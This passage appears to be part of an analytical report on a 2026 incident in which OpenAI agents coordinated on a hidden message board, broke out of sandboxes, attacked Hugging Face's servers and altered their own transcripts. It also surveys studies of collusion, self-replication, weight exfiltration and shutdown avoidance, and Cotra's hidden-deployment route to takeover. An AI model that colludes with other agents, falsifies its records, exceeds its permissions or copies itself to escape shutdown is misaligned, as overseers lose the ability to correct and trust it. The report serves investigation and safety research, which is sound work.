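Only part of what the DeepMind agents did was collusion. An agent that copied a false proof from the library and raced the others to the next problem was imitating a rival, and needed no help from prover-theta. Agents that explained the method in messages were more clearly cooperating.

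The Next Web says the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither account describes a comparison group without the library. The Next Web's claim that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating is therefore untested. Cutting off communication would probably not have stopped prover-theta, but other agents would have had to find the flaw themselves.

### What makes collusion last

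*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether collusion survives a change of participants. Cahyono let collusion develop between pairs of agents, saved their histories and resumed each history with one thing changed. Each agent in a pair checks a piece of code, then decides whether to accept the other's work. A rule allows agents to accept only after reading their partner's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Agents earn points for judging correctly whether the work was sound, and it usually is, so those that obey the rule tend to earn fewer points.

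The design comes from Shi and colleagues (2026), who, according to Cahyono, found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Such a high figure is less surprising when the only permitted answer usually loses points. The experiment also counts an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept, even if they made no agreement. Pairs running GPT-6-Luna never made an explicit agreement, so some of their "collusion" may have been two agents separately deciding that the rule was impractical.

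*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar task and compares it with the July incident, in which agents also faced a test that many of them could not pass honestly. The comparison helps explain why agents break rules, but the July agents did not have to approve one another's work.

Cahyono's later comparisons are more informative than the starting point because each changed condition began from the same 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models. All came from pairs that had already colluded twice, so the results concern how long collusion lasts, not how often it begins. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted work they had not properly checked.

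| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reward continued) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Told the agents that the reward had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Deducted points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Deducted points and sent an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

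Pairs needed the reward to start colluding, but most continued without it as long as they remembered their past. Cahyono also removed one part of each of the three models' memory at a time: past messages, private reflections or the reasons given for each reward. Some collusion continued in eight of the nine cases.

Wiping the memory of only one agent in effect replaced it with a newcomer. Without a reward, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, while its experienced partner still did so in 56 to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. Talking with an experienced partner was not enough to pass on the habit. The newcomers had no notes from their predecessors, unlike the agent that took over much of the work on the July board.

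When the reward continued, Gemini pairs colluded again within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced agent, but in only 4 of 15 runs in which both agents had lost their memory. GPT-6-Luna pairs did so in 15 of 30 and 2 of 15 runs, respectively. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded again in both conditions.

Some pairs without any memory reinvented collusion, because Cahyono had kept the model, the rule and the reward the same. In two of the three models, collusion was more likely to return when one partner was experienced. Replacing participants can therefore slow collusion, but it is a poor remedy if the newcomers face the same incentives.

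Repairing the task worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work for them to check, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, and agents with no memory of colluding accepted none. The agents that had colluded changed at once, without a penalty or a monitor. For the July agents, the nearest equivalent would have been a version of ExploitGym containing only tasks they could solve.

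## Experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown

In every case described so far, agents could return only because someone kept launching them. If a developer stops all its runs and blocks access to the weights, no agent can return unless a copy of the model is already running somewhere else. Several research groups have tested whether models can set up such a copy, usually by telling them to.

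### What an independent copy needs

A model would have to meet five requirements to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. OpenAI itself met four of them for the agents that restarted a message board at the company in July.

| Requirement | Restarting a message board | Surviving the developer's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI supplied them | Agents must steal them, or switch to a public model |
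| Computing power | OpenAI supplied it | Agents must rent or take over machines large enough for the model |
| Starting the copy | OpenAI launched each run | Agents must install the model and its software on an unfamiliar machine |
| Running costs | OpenAI paid them | Agents must find money, or use someone else's machines unnoticed |
| Avoiding removal | Staff had to overlook some folders | The machines' owners must fail to find the copy, or new copies must appear faster than people remove them |

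The agent that opened the July board only had to create a folder, which its ordinary permissions already allowed. Setting up an independent copy is much harder, and creating a folder is no evidence that an agent could do it.

To survive a shutdown, an agent most needs a copy of its model's weights. Copying its prompt and tools to another computer is easy, but the copy is useless if it still has to call a model on the developer's servers. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, mainly tested models with public weights. They point out that if OpenAI turned off the server behind one of its models, the original agent and its replica would both stop.

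The largest models are also hard to move. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times the size of the private test file that agents took from Hugging Face in July. Holding them in memory would take 63 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. OpenAI says only that the internal research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its weights may be much smaller.

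Small models are much cheaper to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety group Palisade Research, used two models that each fit on one processor rented at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,500 a month. The researchers provided the machines in this study and in the other tests of complete copying described below, so no agent had to raise money for them.

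### From separate skills to a working copy

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, separately tests the skills a model needs to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a model on new machines and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

That standard is fairly lenient. If each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A real escape would also require a model to use the skills in sequence. A model with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

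Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and success on AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave each of 32 models ten attempts to copy itself to another device. They told the agent to replicate and gave it access to the target device, but no procedure to follow. The device had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing, transfer the weights and its own program, and start both. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered new requests without depending on the original.

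Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves to a second machine. Larger models succeeded more often, with success rates rising from one attempt in ten for a 14-billion-parameter model to seven in ten for a 123-billion-parameter model. The agents had to solve real problems along the way, but the task was close to one that a system administrator might give an agent for ordinary reasons. The weights were public, and nobody was trying to keep the agents off the second machine.

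### Copies that had to break in first

Air and colleagues added a break-in to the task by telling agents, in more than 1,000 runs, to take over a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. The agents had to work out for themselves how to get in and transfer the files, which came to about 119 gigabytes for the largest model.

However, the researchers made the target easy to break into. They gave the agent the target's address, put a website on it with a single simple flaw and no defences, and left login details for the whole machine where the flaw would expose them. The target also had processors capable of running the model. The agent could read the model's weights, which were stored on its own machine.

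The percentages in this table leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% | 11 of 59 runs |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 64% | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 81% | 13% | None of 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 97% | 81% | 4 of 40 |
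| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 100% | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 100% | 6% | None of 36 |

The study's 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is for installing a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, not for self-replication, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. The same applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which started a working copy of the Alibaba model in 33% of the runs where it did not refuse. It refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all 82 runs was 15%.

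Getting a copy to work was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but left a working copy in only two of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights and started the software but then failed to get the model to answer. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, mostly overcame these problems. Success at hacking therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model can replicate, at least on targets this easy.

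A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, and each new copy carried out the next attack. The researchers had arranged for each copy to find its target at the same address, and they ended the chain after three steps.

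The repeated trials suggest that an unassisted chain would usually break. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, only about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. Retries or a better model would improve those odds considerably. However, agents refused 78% of the runs at the third step, so a copy may decline to continue its predecessor's work.

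Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly", and that the results might look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede much of O'Reilly's point. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable processors, accept connections from the internet and contain a flaw the agent can exploit. They did not test this step. They also note that a copying agent leaves visible signs, such as very large file transfers, though these are common at companies that work with AI. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. OpenAI's handling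 of the alert on 27 June supports their concern about slow responses.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a copy would need expensive processors. They tested small models on the kind of internet-connected device found in homes. The weights of such models are public, so an agent would not need to steal them, and developers could not restrict access to them.

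*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran but generated only 0.39 tokens a second, so a thousand tokens of reasoning and commands would take about 43 minutes.

A second experiment tested whether a model could spread. The researchers built an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices, placed an agent on one and told it to install a working model on the others. GLM-5.2, a much larger public model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

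Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, their prompt told the agents to spread, and the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept that the lack of a password makes the result an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

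Kurtzer's criticism is fair for the spread across eight devices. It applies less to the finding about installation, because a model could not have learned from a password how to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. In a separate test, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

The forecast is less certain than either finding. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate, and they expect a population of copies of such a model to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become about a million in two months. Defenders would therefore have some time to respond at the start, but they could not shut down all the copies from one central point.

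The researchers also tested letting small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Success at the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Notes evidently help even when no copy remembers what came before, as they did for the agent that took over PHASEONE10841's work.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, built a self-spreading program that ran public language models on the machines it had taken over and used the models to plan a tailored attack on each new target. The test network included Linux, Windows and household devices. The program supplied itself with stolen computing power, but people had designed it to spread.

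*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model can write a "genome" that produces a working copy of itself, which can then reproduce. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven public models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. The flagship models ran on remote services, so their genomes could not have included their own weights, and a developer could still have shut down the models that wrote them.

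The smallest models are weak. When Saxton ran one with a billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights, it reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist.

### Whether models try to survive

Most of these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to replicate itself. The evidence on whether a model would try without being told is older and more limited.

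Pan and colleagues tested two shutdown situations. In one, they instructed the agent to avoid termination while it worked, and it found ways to do so. This shows some ability to survive but isn't evidence of a wish to, because survival was the assignment. In the other, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and decided to copy itself first. Nobody had told it to replicate, but it had a long-term goal that it could not complete after a shutdown, which gave it a practical reason to keep a copy running.

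Air and colleagues summarise three similar findings from 2024 and 2025. All of them depended on a situation that made copying attractive:

- Meinke and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a developer would replace them.
- Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it took its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison condition.
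- Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a system for managing many machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

The second study's comparison is the most informative because the chance to take the weights made almost no difference until the model had a reason to use it. In the third study, starting more copies may have been an ordinary response to a heavy workload. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, even as the models' abilities improved.

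In July, agents at OpenAI persisted for days in trying to pass a test. Some ended their own runs early so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation. An agent without that drive could still have tried to copy itself if it decided that a second copy would help it pass.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their release decisions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 replication became only a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version drops it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. A model could now do much better on a replication test without delaying its release, though neither change means that the companies have stopped testing.

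### How close the OpenAI incident came

Patel suggested that agents might have taken their weights out of OpenAI. He based this on their abilities, asking why agents that could keep programs restarting across Hugging Face's machines couldn't do the same at OpenAI. He cited no sign that they had taken their weights, and thought that if they had, the consequences would have been obvious by the time he wrote.

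The comparison with Hugging Face is weak because the programs there contained no model. A hidden copy of the internal research model would have needed the model's weights and enough processors to hold them. Palisade's results support this, since even agents that took over the machine in every attempt often failed to leave a working model on it.

Roon replied that the machines the agents captured were separate from the processors with access to the weights. This is a strong objection if the separation was complete. But the agents moved beyond the machine where they started. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that they gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster, and they also read secrets from a central store. Such secrets can include keys that give access to systems on other machines. OpenAI could resolve the question by saying what those secrets gave access to and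 whether anyone used them to reach weights. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because their investigation ended with the events of 13 July.

The hacking attempts that Transluce traced to September do not suggest an escaped copy either, since OpenAI was still launching new runs of other models.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried about a route to takeover that would not require stolen weights. Agents would first set up a hidden deployment on an AI company's computers, outside the company's control. They would then interfere with the company's security and monitoring, draw in newer models, and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. By the end, governments and armed forces might depend on the same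 systems.

On this route, the company keeps supplying the weights, processors and electricity, and the agents mainly have to avoid removal. The July incident is therefore more relevant than a comparison with self-replication would suggest. Agents had used an OpenAI server for weeks without its security leaders understanding what was there, and later agents regained control with keys that earlier ones had left.

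Cotra's percentage is harder to defend because she gave no scale for measuring the distance. She was comparing how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how far they were willing to deceive, not estimating a probability. On those measures, the change from earlier cases, in which single agents typically edited a test or read an answer file, was very large. But the remaining distance includes staying hidden from people who are looking, which the July agents had barely attempted. Cotra acknowledged that they had not tried hard to be sneaky, but thought they could have done so if they had set out to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

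She expected agents to become capable of establishing a hidden deployment within the following six months, and considered it plausible that the later steps toward a takeover could follow. Those steps depend partly on what companies and governments do, including how much control they hand over and whether they search their own systems.

Some security experts rejected the idea of a rogue AI. Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* quotes an expert who blamed careless engineers and called the AI "a system doing exactly what it was told to do". The expert spoke in July, before the detailed reports, which support the criticism of OpenAI's containment but not the claim that the AI did what it was told. OpenAI had told agents to use only the assigned flaw, and the agents often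 acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds.

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, written after the reports came out, contrasts the "breathless headlines" with the more mundane fact that OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking puzzles. That is a good reason to doubt that the agents were rebelling, but it doesn't answer Cotra's argument, which requires only that agents pursue a goal their developer did not intend and find it useful to keep people from interfering. The agents' goal of getting past an imaginary judge was also mundane, and several hundred of them entered another company's servers in pursuit of it.

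The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut has a more useful way to rank such events than Cotra's single percentage. He separates break-ins and breakouts, which have happened, from full escape and insider infiltration, which he calls hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in by agents that had first broken out of their sandboxes. Full escape would require a working copy beyond the developer's reach, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

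The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also grades such incidents, placing three from the summer that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. But it appeared on 6 August, before OpenAI published its full account of what agents had done inside the company's network.

Those later details make insider infiltration the harder of Sourbut's categories to judge. The agents of 19 July had administrator rights inside the company, but they were still running as part of a test that OpenAI had launched and could end. They would have infiltrated the company in the sense that worries Cotra only if some had kept running after OpenAI believed it had stopped them all.

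## What evidence each part of the claim requires

An agent that survived a shutdown and a new agent that found the old agent's files could post the same message, so the message alone would not show which had happened. Every part of the claim is open to similar doubts. For each part, this table gives an observation that would support it, the strongest rival explanation and a test that could distinguish between the two explanations.

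| Part of the claim | Supporting observation | Strongest rival | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | One run posts a message, and another reads it and acts on it | A person or a script wrote the posts, or one run used several names | Trace messages to the runs that wrote them and the runs that acted on them |
| Concealment | Agents disguise or delete something that a particular reader would otherwise see | The messages are only shorthand, or nobody looked | Tell some agents that this reader is absent, and see whether they stop |
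| Division of work | Agents take different parts of a job and use each other's results | Agents with different tasks did different things anyway, and analysts saw a plan in it | Block messages within some groups, and count how often agents repeat work |
| Return after revocation | Agents communicate or regain access after the cut | The developer launched new runs with the same model and prompt, and they had the same idea | Repeat the launch with and without the earlier runs' files |
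| Continuity of identity | A later agent knows what an earlier one knew | The later agent has the same weights or has read the earlier one's files | Check the launch records, and ask for a fact that the earlier run received but never wrote down |

To test for concealment, an experimenter can change who the agents think will read their transcripts. The July agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they expected an AI judge to read them. An experimenter could tell half of a new group, truthfully, that there is no judge. If only the other half tried to alter their transcripts, they must have wanted to fool the judge. If both halves tried, they probably wanted to fool someone else, perhaps the developer's staff.

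Runs with the same weights and similar prompts can behave alike without any contact. OpenAI describes two agents that independently gained the same unauthorised access to the machine running their sandboxes on 9 July. To show that an agent copied a method from another, an investigator has to find where it read about the method before using it. Shared weights may also make communication easier. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents understood very cryptic messages because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

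The last test in the table works only if nobody has trained the model on the earlier run's transcript, since training could have put the fact into the weights. If nobody has, a correct answer would be good evidence that the earlier run was still going. A handle or a digital signature would be much weaker evidence, because a new run can copy it.

### How far each kind of record can be trusted

Posts alone are the weakest evidence. From about 18,000 posts, collusion.wiki could reconstruct the agents' tasks in some detail, but not determine whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents. It had none of the chains of thought that might explain the agents' motives. The archive is also incomplete, because the wiki reliably saved only edits longer than 64 characters.

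Server logs are better evidence of what happened and when, especially if the server sends copies somewhere agents cannot reach, but they often don't show who was responsible. Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the company did not know which model was behind them when it announced the break-in. OpenAI had a similar problem on its own package server in June, because many runs shared a credential and a log entry under it could have come from any of them.

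Transcripts connect an action to a particular run, and chains of thought can add the reason. But a written reason does not prove what caused the action, since the model might have acted the same way without writing it. Experimenters can check this by changing the reasoning and watching what the agent does next, as Fish and colleagues did when they inserted a sentence about price wars into pricing agents' plans. Missing reasoning is harder to interpret, because an agent that never writes about fooling its developer may have no such intention, or may have acted on one without writing it down.

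Controlled reruns are the strongest evidence of causes, because the experimenter can remove one possible cause and leave the rest in place. As evidence of why a message board came back, posts are the weakest, followed in increasing strength by server logs, transcripts, chains of thought and reruns. Server logs are better evidence of whether a revocation worked than transcripts or chains of thought, because agents can alter their transcripts or be wrong about their own access. Logs lose this advantage if agents become administrators of the server that keeps them.

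Reruns have weaknesses too. A model trained on text from after August 2026 may have read about the July board, so it would not be inventing the idea itself. Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

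### Tracing messages on the July board

Wijk and colleagues' investigation is the best example so far of combining these records. OpenAI gave them a copy of the part of the package server that held the July board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the agents' "zz" marker. Most of those were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

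Working with an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found no sign that agents had meant them as messages, although more than 90% of a random sample related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Without this check, a message in another format could have gone unnoticed.

The investigators wanted to find out how many of the relevant agents their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found a run that had probably written the message, or had written a script that posted it, but not the moment of posting. It could not trace the remaining message to any transcript.

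Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone does not quite support this, since 99 matches out of 100 are also compatible with a true share just under 95%. The AI agent had instructions to try creative methods when a search failed, so some of the six less certain matches could be false. The 93 exact matches are more reliable, because a person can compare each message with the command that created it.

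Tracing messages back to agents' transcripts is the right way to address the suspicion that people posted on Moltbook. If a transcript contains the command that created a message, a person did not type the message by hand. Tracing also shows whether two handles belong to one run, but not whether anyone read a message or acted on it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read. The model scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. These scores are better evidence for a claim about divided work than a count of messages, although the model could have misjudged them. The resulting database held about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than agents had posted. They think it included many messages that agents had tried and failed to send.

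An earlier tracing exercise shows that a partial collection can be misleading. On their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. They sampled 100 messages and judged 15 to be about the Hugging Face attack, but could trace only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger sample of about 300 messages about the attack, OpenAI traced 25% and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

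OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which changed some basic conclusions. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. On that visit they also made one of their main findings, that agents had successfully altered records of their own actions. Their first search for deception had missed this.

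### What the investigation could not settle

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so AI agents had to do most of the reading. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect there were others.

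An experimenter could measure this kind of error by running the same analysis on a scrambled board. The scrambled board would keep the agents' messages but shuffle the senders and replies at random, so that any teams were accidental. If the AI analysts still described coordinators and loyal teams, their account of the real board would deserve less trust. The investigators also suggest that better prompts could have reduced some of the errors.

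OpenAI's selection of transcripts created a less obvious limit. OpenAI built the first collection by searching for signs of the break-in, so it contained many agents that had taken part. The later set, which came from a simpler search for the board's address, was a fairer sample of the board's users but excluded the tens of thousands of runs that never found the board. Wijk and colleagues could therefore describe what the board's users did, but could not compare them with similar agents that worked alone. The excluded runs that had the same impossible tasks would have been a useful, though imperfect, comparison group.

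Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts, and some records were also incomplete for other reasons. The investigators estimate that resets of the agents' computing environments erased the record of 3 to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stopped too early. In one case, a script was still posting about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the computing cluster that ran the package server, so they could already have changed or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. Agents also exchanged some files and messages elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server took place on this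 board.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated when each action took place from moments when agents had seen a clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test somewhat understates the method's error, because known times tend to cluster and the method is least accurate where they are sparse.

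These timing errors matter little for a handover that took place over several hours. They matter more for deciding which agent invented something, such as the method of altering transcripts that spread on the board. The investigators think earlier inventors of similar methods may not have publicised them well, but they can't rule out that the times are wrong.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it withheld details such as the number of resets and the agents' exact budgets. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, of which OpenAI let them publish thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is more useful than no account of what was removed.

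The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run its models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Findings that the investigators could check against exact messages and commands probably deserve the most weight, and general descriptions of what the agents were like deserve less.

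OpenAI also set the dates, which ended on 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's own report covers the later break-in to its systems, and the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Outside researchers have not examined the 19 July transcripts in comparable detail, even though the agents in them are the clearest example of inheritance.

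### An invented experiment on old messages and old habits

A controlled experiment could test whether new agents inherit a message board from earlier agents or reinvent it. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs 40 tests, each with 50 agents on a separate package server. All the agents use the same model and have the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks. The developer leaves the messages and files from an earlier board on 20 of the servers and wipes them from the other 20. A test counts as producing a board if at least two of the new agents exchange messages within two days.

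| Condition | Boards in outcome A | Boards in outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages left in place | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Old messages wiped | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In outcome A, wiping the server makes almost no difference to whether a board appears. The new agents usually reinvent it, so deleting old messages would be a poor way to prevent one. Agents that found old messages may still have saved several hours by reading them. The developer could check this by comparing how quickly boards appeared and how much the agents accomplished on wiped and unwiped servers.

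Twenty tests in each condition are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of the old messages, though they are enough to rule out a very large one. The observed difference is five percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 points in one direction to 27 in the other.

In outcome B, the old messages account for most of the boards. If wiping had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about three times in a million. Engineers could greatly reduce the number of boards by removing what earlier agents left behind. But three boards still appeared on empty servers, so agents sometimes reinvented them. If the true rate were 15% per test, another 20 tests on empty servers would have a 96% chance of producing at least one board (1 − 0.85²⁰).

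Neither outcome shows why agents reinvent boards. To find out, the developer needs a third group of 20 tests on wiped servers, using a model that never had a channel for contacting other agents during training. Suppose the usual model produces 17 boards, as in outcome A. If the model trained without a channel produces 16, training with one is probably not necessary, and any similarly capable model in this position might reinvent them. If it produces only two, the usual model probably learned to do this from training with a channel.

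For the third group, a better comparison than an earlier version of the model would be a twin that the developer trains for just as long on the same tasks, with every way of leaving messages blocked. A version saved before the first board appeared would be convenient, but it would also have had less training in everything else, and might fail to start a board simply because it was less capable. Training a twin is expensive, though a developer could begin with a smaller model.

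The developer could then also give the twin the old messages. If it rarely started a board on an empty server but readily joined one when it found old messages, a few agents with the habit could draw in many without it. The developer could also reword the prompt to see whether one phrase was leading agents to ask for help, and replace the impossible tasks to see whether agents start boards when they don't need them.

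None of these tests would show that an individual agent had survived. To test that, the developer would cancel the credentials of some running agents, stop others completely, and watch both groups. If access returned only in the group still running, those agents would be the likely cause. The developer would also have to delay launching new agents, because their activity could be mistaken for the old agents regaining access.

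### Whether a group outdoes a single agent

Evidence that agents divided their work doesn't establish that they gained from it, because a group can also succeed more often just by making more attempts. In another invented example, an agent working alone has a 2% chance of solving a hard task. If 100 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If 100 agents sharing a message board also solved the task in 87% of trials, the board would not have improved their success rate.

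A fair test would therefore give the same total budget to three arrangements:

- 100 agents that share a board, with a million tokens each.
- 100 agents that cannot communicate, with a million tokens each.
- One agent with 100 million tokens and a place to keep notes.

The difference between the first two arrangements measures what communication adds. The third shows whether a single agent could have used the same resources better. Suppose that, out of 50 tasks, the group with a board solves 31, the separate agents solve 20 between them and the single agent solves 24. In that case the board helped, and the group did better than the single agent. If the single agent had solved 35, the board would still have helped, but giving the whole budget to one agent would have worked better than dividing the work.

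The experimenter has to count every token that agents use to read messages, since otherwise coordination would appear to use no tokens. The experimenter also has to measure time separately, because 100 agents working in parallel will usually finish much sooner than one agent. The experimenter should count completed tasks, not impressive-looking intermediate steps such as the July agents' tools for fooling an imaginary judge.

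The agents' experiments on the scorer make a fair comparison harder. Only a group could use the results, partly because each run was allowed one submission. Another test could let a single agent submit many times, or run 100 agents one after another, each with notes from its predecessors. If the agents run in sequence did as well as the group, the group's advantage would have come from many attempts and shared notes rather than from working at the same time.

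### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

Most of these experiments require access that only developers can give. On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

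METR had reason to expect more than an occasional case. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped their sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done.

The proposal has two parts. The first covers what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they colluded or tried to deceive people. In the second, investigators would look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought investigators could publish basic facts sooner if they began with a narrower one.

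The table compares the access METR asked for with what Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all of the July board's users |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
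| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Outside the agreed scope |

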